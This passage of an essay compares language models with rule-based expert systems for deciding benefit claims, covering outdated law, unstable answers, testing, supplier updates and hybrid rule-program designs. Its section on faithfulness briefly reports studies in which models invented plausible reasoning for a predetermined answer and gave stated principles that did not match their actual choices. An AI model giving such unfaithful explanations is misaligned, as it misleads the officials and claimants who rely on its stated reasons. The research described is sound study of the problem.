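Wrong facts are as damaging to a language model's advice as they were to an expert system's. If an officer wrongly enters that a parent has no child under five, a language model will probably leave out the same earnings rule that MR-ABW left out. If the model is also given the application form, its reply might include a question about the child's date of birth.

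But a language model can also misread the form. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), Rastogi had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing among candidates, each with a short profile, and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of their specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact they said was missing. The best current models would very likely do much better. An expert system doesn't make this mistake, since it won't report a date of birth as missing when the date is in its memory.

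### New law, old law

A language model can use a new provision as soon as someone adds it to the prompt. This removes much of the programming that made expert systems expensive to maintain. But the model may also have learned the old provision in training.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measured this with 115 questions about German statutes that had changed after the models' training data ended. One question concerns a tenant who objects by email when a landlord ends the tenancy. Before January 2025 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough.

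| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1: right outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: right version of the law | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its training | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Statutes in force on the relevant date | 83% | 73–75% | 83–87% | 70–71% |

Many of the questions had a yes or no answer, so 40% is worse than guessing. Because the researchers designed the questions so that the old law would give the wrong result, a model that remembered that law well would get them wrong. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

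Newer models will have learned these particular amendments, but the problem returns with each new amendment. The large improvement came from giving the model only the provisions in force on the relevant date. Removing the date filter reduced accuracy substantially.

The newest version of a law can also be the wrong one to apply. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that a case is usually governed by the version in force when the relevant events happened. If parliament raises the heating allowance's income limit from £300 to £320 this winter, a late claim for last winter may still depend on the £300 limit. Prior and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 113 German questions of this kind 35% of the time unaided, 64% with web search and about 80% with date-filtered statutes. Web search worked noticeably better for recent events than for older ones.

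When the law changes, an agency therefore needs to keep the old versions of its guidance, label each with the dates it covers and give the model the right one. That is much less work than rewriting Edge's rules, but someone who knows the law still has to do it.

### Reading and testing

An officer who doubts Joan's £250 can ask someone to read the rule that produced it. The rule requires household income below £300, so the reader can compare it with the statute and learn how the program will treat every claimant who reaches that rule. Tests at £299 and £300 would confirm this. Together, the reading and the tests show that the program decides a whole class of cases correctly, provided the facts are right.

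Nobody can read a language model in this way. If it gets Joan's case right at £299, it will probably also be right at £298, but nobody can prove that. It may also get the same case right during testing and wrong a week later.

A tester can expose a deterministic fault with one well-chosen case. Colorado's system, for example, would have refused a suitable pregnant applicant every time a tester entered her case. If a model is wrong at random, the number of tries needed depends on how often it fails. If it is wrong with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error needs enough tries to bring that figure down to 5%.

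| How often the system gets this case wrong | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Every time | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

All of these tries concern one case in one wording.

By the same formula, Groothuis's sample of 200 housing decisions, which contained no content errors, could rule out with 95% confidence only error rates above about 1.5%, or some 15,300 decisions a year. An auditor could have narrowed the range of possible error rates by reading the Dutch housing system's rules, but an auditor of a language model has to rely much more heavily on the sample.

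To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or about 1,000 decisions a year at that volume, an agency would need 2,995 answers with no errors. If an expert spent ten minutes checking each answer against the law, the check would take about 500 hours. An agency might pay for that once, but it would have to repeat much of the work whenever the law or the model changed.

### How consistent the models are

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave leading models of the time 500 hard legal questions based on real cases. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes gave different answers about which party should win when asked the identical question again. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also reports unstable answers about the ordinary meaning of words in law, the sort of question that Dayal and Johnson raised about houseboats.

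Setting the temperature to zero improves consistency more for some models than for others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. The setting reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. CLIKChat, the Australian tool for veterans' claims staff, runs on GPT-4.1 mini, but it summarises policy instead of grading answers, so its answers could change more or less often.

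*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested more recent models on work that resembles an officer's. The test used 70 requests, each to judge whether public documents about a blood glucose meter satisfied a particular requirement. Suzuki sent every request to 14 commercial deployments (each a model reached through a particular service) five times on each of two days. Twelve deployments either rejected a temperature setting of zero or ignored it.

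Twelve deployments also changed their conclusion on at least one request. Within one day, GPT-6 Astra did so on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's service, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 11 through Anthropic's. The cited passages changed more often, on 23 requests for Claude Opus 5.5. For example, one requirement called for at least two meters and ten measurements at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the device met this requirement, citing a study that used ten meters. In another, it cited different studies from the same document and concluded the opposite. In the other three runs, its answer was that it couldn't tell.

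Governments bought expert systems partly so that two people with the same facts would get the same result, but with most of these deployments, two people with identical documents could get different recommendations. Suzuki didn't measure which conclusions were correct, and human reviewers would probably disagree about some of these requirements too.

An agency can avoid this problem by running the model itself. Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a dedicated machine with settings that stopped other requests from affecting the result, and all 700 outputs were identical. When the machine handled several requests at once, these settings made the work take 18% longer. Suzuki's company built the system, so it has an interest in the comparison. Getting identical outputs also does not solve the problem of wording.

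*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition and rewording together. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average they were consistently right, across repeated tries and all four variants, on only 85.8% of the groups.

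That figure probably understates how reliable the models would be in a benefit office. The researchers built the groups from questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing something in a picture, while questions about benefits are mostly text. Even so, the single-try accuracy figures that agencies usually publish would hide much of the inconsistency that remains.

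### Why shared errors break the arithmetic

The results from Kelly and colleagues also show that errors aren't spread evenly. The best models answered correctly on all 16 tries, four at each of four variants, for about 86% of the groups. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore have clustered in a minority of questions, which means the models are more reliable than their single-try scores on most questions and much less reliable on a few.

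Clustering matters for testing because the formula assumes that each test is a separate chance to find an error. Groothuis's housing sample satisfies that assumption because she drew decisions at random from the whole year. If one faulty rule had affected 1.5% of that year's decisions, each draw would have had a 1.5% chance of picking an affected one. But her result can't be applied to the following year, when a single badly coded amendment could have made thousands of decisions wrong.

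An agency that tests a chatbot before launch rarely has a random sample of real questions. Suppose that 1% of its guidance pages are out of date and that every question about those pages gets a wrong answer. If testers ask one question about each of 300 randomly chosen pages, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they ask 30 questions about each of ten randomly chosen pages, they have only about a 10% chance. Testers could report 300 correct answers in either case, even though the second test covers only ten pages.

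Shared errors also make a second model less effective at checking the first. If the first model is wrong 5% of the time and the checker misses a random tenth of those errors, 0.5% of the final answers would be wrong. But if half of the errors come from an outdated page that the checker also relies on, it would miss all of those and a tenth of the rest, and about 2.75% of the final answers would be wrong. The incomplete list of internet standards had much the same effect on the models that Shah and colleagues tested.

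Using models from different suppliers may reduce the overlap in their errors, but it doesn't remove it. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in all three runs. If each model had failed 16% of the questions independently, all eight would almost never have failed the same question. The overlap could be smaller for questions about benefit law, but an agency would have to measure it.

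Shared errors have the advantage that an agency can trace them. DEWR could identify 964 people because one automatic step had cancelled all their payments. If a language model had given wrong advice to one person in a hundred at random, finding one of them would do little to help the agency identify the others. The agency would need to have kept every answer and have someone reread them.

### Whether the reasons are the real reasons

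*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the American rule that a court reviews "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action" and distrusts explanations the agency thought of later. An expert system's trace suits this rule better than a language model's explanation, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Researchers have found models inventing their reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. In some cases, the model had been given an answer and made up a plausible argument for it. The researchers could see this in the model's internal activity but not in the text it wrote.

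The working that many models write out before they answer is hard to interpret too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two steps in a geometry solution where a model stopped to check for a mistake. The steps read almost the same, but one made no difference to the model's chance of reaching the right answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models asked to pick out the steps that mattered did better than a simple baseline but missed a great deal. The solutions came from small open models working on maths problems, so larger models might write more revealing ones.

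There is also good evidence that a model's stated reasons help predict what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using other language models as observers. For example, an observer saw a model's answer about one patient and had to predict its answer about a slightly different patient. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, seeing the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written for it by another model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, although Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models.

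But some explanations misled every observer, in roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

An agency could run a similar test on its own tool. If the model's answer is that Joan gets £250 because her household income is £270, a tester can change Dennis's income to £10 and see whether the amount rises to £400. If the tester changes Dennis's name instead, the amount should stay the same.

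A model's explanation can be useful for a decision letter even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. If an officer checks the £270 and the limit, agrees with the explanation and decides on that basis, she has her own reason for the decision. If she approves the draft without checking it, she has no reason of her own, and the letter falsely implies that someone considered the case. *Record Sufficiency* cites a suggestion that English law may need a way for officials to show that they did more than adopt a system's output.

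A true reason for a refusal may still be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines refusals that have several independent grounds when the letter gives only one, so resolving that one doesn't change the outcome. If Joan's household income is too high and she also lives in a care home, a letter that mentions only her income could lead her to apply again when her income falls, and she would be refused again. An expert system that stops at the first failed condition has the same fault, but a programmer can make it check the remaining conditions.

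### When the supplier changes the model

A hosted language model can change without the agency doing anything, whereas an expert system's rules stay the same until someone in charge of it changes them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers update models, safety policies and the surrounding software without changing the address that customers use. Suzuki's results may include an example. Within each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same conclusion on all five tries at every request, but on one or two of the 70 requests the second day's conclusion differed from the first day's. The model's name had not changed, and a one-day test would have found no variation in its conclusions.

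Suppliers also retire old models, usually within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). An agency that kept a tool for ten years would have to change its model about seven to ten times. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that new instructions or documents can also alter a tool's behaviour, even though its code looks the same.

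*RADE* (2026) proposes checking a new version by running the same requests through it and the old one, counting how many outcomes change, and having someone examine those cases. In Suzuki's study, two runs of the same request through Claude Opus 5.5 reached different conclusions about 8% of the time. At that rate, an agency testing 500 claims would see about 40 outcomes change even if the supplier had altered nothing. The agency should therefore run the old version twice first, to learn how much variation is normal.

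*RADE* also warns that the count misses changes within an answer if it records only whether the system answered, declined or passed the case to a person. For benefit claims, the agency should also compare the amounts and the provisions cited.

*Test Before You Deploy* recommends blocking an update until it has passed the customer's own tests. This is sensible, but it works only if the supplier lets the customer stay on the old version until then. An agency that runs an open model on its own machines can decide when to change, though it then has to maintain the machines. The Australian penalty system went wrong because the software wasn't updated when the law changed. An agency that uses a hosted model has to watch for changes to the model as well as changes to the law.

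### What language models do better

An expert system contains only the questions its designers thought of. CEST had no obvious place to record that a referee could withdraw from a match without penalty, and officers using Edge had no easy way to follow up a contradictory answer. A language model can process both kinds of information from an ordinary letter and generate questions about whatever is unclear.

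A language model could also have helped with the Dutch sanctions. Given the file and article 14(2), it could list the circumstances the officer must weigh and point out which ones nobody had mentioned. If Joan's household income came to £320, it could remind the officer of the hardship power. Rule-based systems can show reminders too, but they can't read a file and detect that a claimant has written about being unable to pay for heating.

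This argument is strong, but there is little direct evidence for it. Majithia and colleagues argue that language models suit questions that depend on a person's circumstances, but their test compares each answer with an expected one and doesn't measure whether a model notices a missing fact. The German study supports the argument indirectly. When given the right statutes, both models in the test of recent amendments reached the right outcome in more than 80% of short invented cases, although their legal reasoning was fully correct in only about half.

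However, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* reports that Zhao and colleagues found language models little better than chance at detecting incomplete justifications for rule-governed decisions. Detecting such gaps is close to what the Dutch officers needed. It's unclear whether a current model would do as badly if given a list of the required circumstances.

An agency could test fairly cheaply whether a language model can spot omissions in files. It could mix old files in which reviewers had found an omission with complete ones, then count how many omissions the model flagged and how many false alarms it raised. Each false alarm would take the officer a minute or two, which makes this a safer job for a language model than proposing an amount. A missed omission would do no extra harm as long as the officer still read the file. But an officer who gets a list of three missing circumstances may well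 stop looking for a fourth, so the test should also measure what officers find with and without the list.

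## Rule programs as a check on language models

An office can use a language model and a rule base together. The model can read Joan's letter, and a program whose rules people can inspect can do the calculation. The program could come from rules as code, an approach in which a government writes an official version of its rules that computers can apply directly. The model can extract the facts for the program, draft the program's rules, or give an answer that the program checks.

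### The model extracts the facts

Suppose Joan's daughter writes that her mother is 74, lives in her own house and has £180 a week, and that Dennis moved in over the summer and has £90. The system would handle the letter like this:

1. The model fills in the facts that the rules need: Joan's age on 1 November, her home, whether she has a partner living with her, and both incomes.
2. The rule program applies provisions 1 to 3 to those facts and returns £250.
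3. The program prints the rules and facts it used, for the officer and the decision letter.

Errors can still enter at the first step. It isn't clear from the letter whether Dennis is a partner or a lodger, and if the model guesses wrong, the program will calculate correctly from the wrong facts. If the model overlooks Dennis, a program that treats anything it can't prove as false will treat Joan as living alone and award £400. A safer program would distinguish "no" from "not stated" and ask for the missing fact. The program's own rules can also be wrong or out of date, as before.

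*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with models working alone on invented cases under simplified sections of the US tax code. In the combined version, the model translated each case into Prolog facts, and hand-written rules were applied to those facts to reach an answer.

| Model | Tax amounts, alone | Tax amounts, with rules | Yes/no questions, alone | Yes/no questions, with rules |
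|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82% | 83% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 88% | 95% | 87% |

The rules helped the older model a great deal on questions about amounts, but helped the newer models only a little. On yes/no questions, the models did better without the rules. This may be because a model has to translate each case into the exact terms the program expects, and it can interpret a case correctly but still use different terms.

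The rule program's advantage was clearer when the researchers changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases, much as a government does every year. On yes/no questions that needed a calculation, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 73% when it worked alone but stayed at 95% with the program. The researchers think models had partly memorised the original cases. They produced the new expected answers by running the same rule program, so the program couldn't be wrong about the law, and the experiment measured only how well the models translated the facts.

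*Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a similar system for part of Dutch insolvency law, in which people write the rules and a model only supplies the inputs. It notes that rule programs suit tax law better because it has fewer vague terms. When terms are vague, most of the legal work is deciding the inputs, which this design leaves to the model.

### The model drafts the rules

A model can also write the program, which then runs without it:

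1. The agency gives the model the statute and asks for rules, each labelled with the provision it comes from.
2. A lawyer compares every rule with its provision.
3. Testers run cases whose answers people have worked out from the statute.
4. Once the agency approves the program, officers use it like any expert system.

The model might leave out the hardship provision or misstate a limit, and the lawyer and testers might miss the error. *Catala* introduces a programming language of the same name, meant to make the lawyer's comparison easier because lawyers and programmers can both read and edit the code. Writing Catala code by hand takes a lot of work, so Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a test of how well models can write it. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), 88.8% of the code GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law followed Catala's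 grammar, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the code matched the law.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes how researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tried the approach on American benefit rules, using GPT-4o. In one experiment, the model filled in a template of food stamp rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From its training alone, it got every income and asset limit wrong. With passages from the state manuals, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long a household's approval lasts in Georgia, where the model supplied a value even though the researchers' documents didn't include one.

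In another experiment, researchers asked for a complete program to decide whether a food stamp applicant in Georgia had to register for work. They supplied the relevant policy and tried three kinds of instruction.

| Instructions | Resulting program |
|---|---|
| Short | Gave wrong results and could crash, because one rule used the applicant's school status and the program never asked for it |
| Detailed | The best of the three, but only partly correct, with limits written into the code where they would be hard to update |
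| In stages: summary, outline, code | Didn't run |

The researchers had expected the stages to help, but each stage lost details from the one before. For example, the outline exempted everyone who cared for another person, although the policy exempted only those caring for a child under six or someone who was incapacitated.

Models have improved greatly since those tests in 2024. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had newer models turn 26 US tax forms and their instructions into code, with a separate function for each calculated line. An automatic process ran the code on sample returns and sent faulty lines back to the model for repair. The researchers then tested the finished programs on other returns, written by accountants. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 66% of returns entirely right when it answered directly with web search. The program it wrote in a single pass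 got 95% right, and the repaired version got 100%. The gap is large, though the comparison may not be exact, because the percentages suggest that the direct answers were tested on 50 returns and the programs on 40.

A program can get a perfect score and still contain errors, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches, or alternative paths, in the code. Han and colleagues also picked 50 lines at random from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and compared them with a human-written version. An AI coding tool proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Claude had made the mistake in six of the seven. In the other, the human version gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions. Repairs can also make a program less accurate. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-6's first draft was right on every return,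 but a program produced with a different repair method was right on only 86%.

The tests may be too weak. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a Prolog program that produced three amounts of tax for the same return: $7,208, $5,820 and $964. Its rules omitted the lower limits of the tax brackets, so several brackets applied at once. The program passed because the test checked only whether it could derive $7,208. A draft of provision 3 that omitted the words "£200 or more" would have the same fault. A household with £180 a week would be entitled to both £400 and £250, and the draft would pass a test that checked only for £400.

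Errors that the model and the reviewer share are even harder to find. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had four models write programs that decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date. He compared their results with those of a program based on his own reading of the law, and with what companies had stated in 10,901 annual disclosures. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had exactly the provisions it needed, its programs' results matched those of Bae's program 98.9% of the time. A reviewer who relied on his own reading would have thought the drafts almost perfect, but they matched the companies' own statements only 89.0% of the time.

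The companies may have been wrong about their own status, and much of the gap seems to come from facts the programs lacked, such as who owned a company. But the disclosures also provided evidence about a provision with two possible readings, which no court or ministry had settled. They supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the readings gave different results. An agency could compare a drafted rule base with past decisions and appeals in the same way, as long as it investigates the differences without assuming that the old decisions were right.

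Whoever tests a model should also keep the test answers away from it. Bae discarded his first round of results because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, the programs that a model wrote without being given any law always contained the correct revenue limit. When Bae isolated the model from the project files, 60% of its programs for the same cases contained the correct limit.

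### The program checks the model's answer

In the remaining design, the model and the rule program each work out an answer:

1. The model reads the letter and the official guidance and proposes an amount with reasons.
2. The rule program calculates an amount from the facts on file.
3. If the amounts match, the system accepts the answer.
4. If they differ, an officer sees both, along with the model's reasons and the program's rules, and decides.

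Suppose the language model proposes £400 because the letter mentions rent from Dennis, but the file lists him as Joan's partner and the rule program returns £250. The difference shows the officer that they need to judge whether Dennis is a tenant or Joan's partner.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested a similar design on 100 invented tax cases. The same model answered directly and also translated the facts for a hand-written rule program, using five similar worked cases as examples. If the model's amount differed from the program's, the case went to an expert.

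| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Sent to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model alone | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model extracts facts, program calculates | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both methods must agree | 47 | 0 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | Model alone | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Model extracts facts, program calculates | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Both methods must agree | 71 | 5 | 24 |

GPT-4.1's record of no wrong answers is encouraging, but 47 correct answers rule out only error rates above about 6%. With GPT-5, five wrong answers passed the check. If its two methods had made mistakes independently, both would have been wrong in only about two cases out of 100 (24% × 9%), and they would rarely have produced the same wrong amount. The methods must have shared some mistakes, which isn't surprising when the same model reads the same text twice. An agency would get a better check if the program's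 facts came from another source, such as a claim form or an income database.

Checking also costs money. Jurayj and colleagues counted $270 for each case sent to an expert and added the cost of penalties and overpaid tax. For GPT-5, requiring agreement reduced errors but raised the estimated cost from about $16 a case to $65. On those figures, an agency would skip the check. But the estimate gives a small loss the same small weight whoever bears it, and £150 may matter more to Joan than a few minutes of an officer's time do to the agency.

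Errors can also enter through over-reliance, if the program is right in most disagreements and officers start approving its figure without reading the letter.

### Examining the rules for lawfulness

These designs all need a rule program that states the law correctly, and someone has to check that it does. Marlies van Eck, a co-author of the 2020 account of system-level bureaucracy, led a Dutch experiment in doing this. It began with DUO, the student finance agency, which made all its decision rules available for research. Her slides on regels.overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, describe a five-month project that brought together three kinds of reviewer:

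- People who design similar systems looked at the quality of the rules and the design.
- Legal experts looked at whether the rules complied with legislation and the principles of good administration.
- Auditors looked at the risk of unlawful decisions and spending.

Each group was to examine both the decision rules and how staff made them. The reviewers soon found that they couldn't understand the rules without first learning how the staff worked. The agency struggled to find the necessary documents, and even experts couldn't study the automated decisions directly in the time available. The project therefore switched to having staff show and explain what they did.

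This helped the reviewers map the steps between a statute and a decision, which include informal policy, analysis, a functional design, written rules, fine-tuning and code. The map is useful because the statute's meaning can change at any step. For example, a program may accurately implement an informal policy that departs from the statute.

The slides list a method, a community and better understanding as the results, but include no findings on whether any particular rule was lawful. The method seems good for finding where to look. But it depends heavily on what staff say, and some senior officials in the Australian penalty system believed in human checks that didn't exist. Reviewers would still have to trace at least some rules from the statute to the code. Han and colleagues' comparison of 50 lines suggests that AI tools could do part of that tracing if a lawyer first settles what the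 statute means.

### Whether the old maintenance burden returns

An agency that adds a rule program to a language model has to maintain the program, the model's guidance and the connection between them. Double maintenance contributed to Edge's failure, which raises the question of why an agency would choose it again.

Supporters can reply that models have made rules much cheaper to write and test. Han and colleagues point out that Direct File, the US tax authority's online filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, while their method generated more than 10,000 lines of tax code automatically. Direct File was a complete public service, so the comparison overstates the saving, but models probably do make the programming cheaper.

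Programming was only part of the work, though. Somebody still has to find the relevant law and work out what it means. In Bae's study, one important rule, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, was in a transitional provision outside the main text. Adding it and a related rule raised his program's agreement with the companies by about five percentage points for 2015 to 2017. A model can draft such a rule in seconds, but only if someone gives it the provision. Digital Government Hub says it's unclear how much effort models save overall, and suggests that work may shift from programmers to policy analysts. That shift seems the most likely outcome for an agency with complicated law.

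Because drafting rules with a model takes little work, it could also help an agency notice changes in the law. Whenever a section is amended, a model could draft the rule again from the new text, and the agency could run the draft and the existing program on the same stored cases. A draft from Australia's amended section 42AF(2) would probably have included the officer's decision about whether to cancel. The existing program left that decision out, so the results would have differed, giving someone a reason to read the section.

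### Law that a rule program can't apply

Vague standards and discretion still need a person's judgement, which a rule program can only record. Bae gives the example of German hospitals, which normally must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to be allowed to keep offering them. Insurers decide whether a hospital qualifies, partly by judging whether there are "justified substantial doubts", and no fixed threshold could have reproduced their decisions. Among hospital sites below the minimum, the share allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64% within the four years he studied.

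Discretion causes a problem when a program checks a model's answer, because both can produce a refusal that nobody has properly considered. If Joan's household income were £320, for example, a program with only provisions 1 to 3 and a model whose answer left out provision 4 would both refuse her. The answers would match, so no officer would see the claim. An agency should send every refusal that involves a discretionary power to an officer, even when the program and the model give the same answer. The program can then hold back the refusal letter until the officer has recorded a decision on hardship, a safeguard like the one in the Australian veterans' system.
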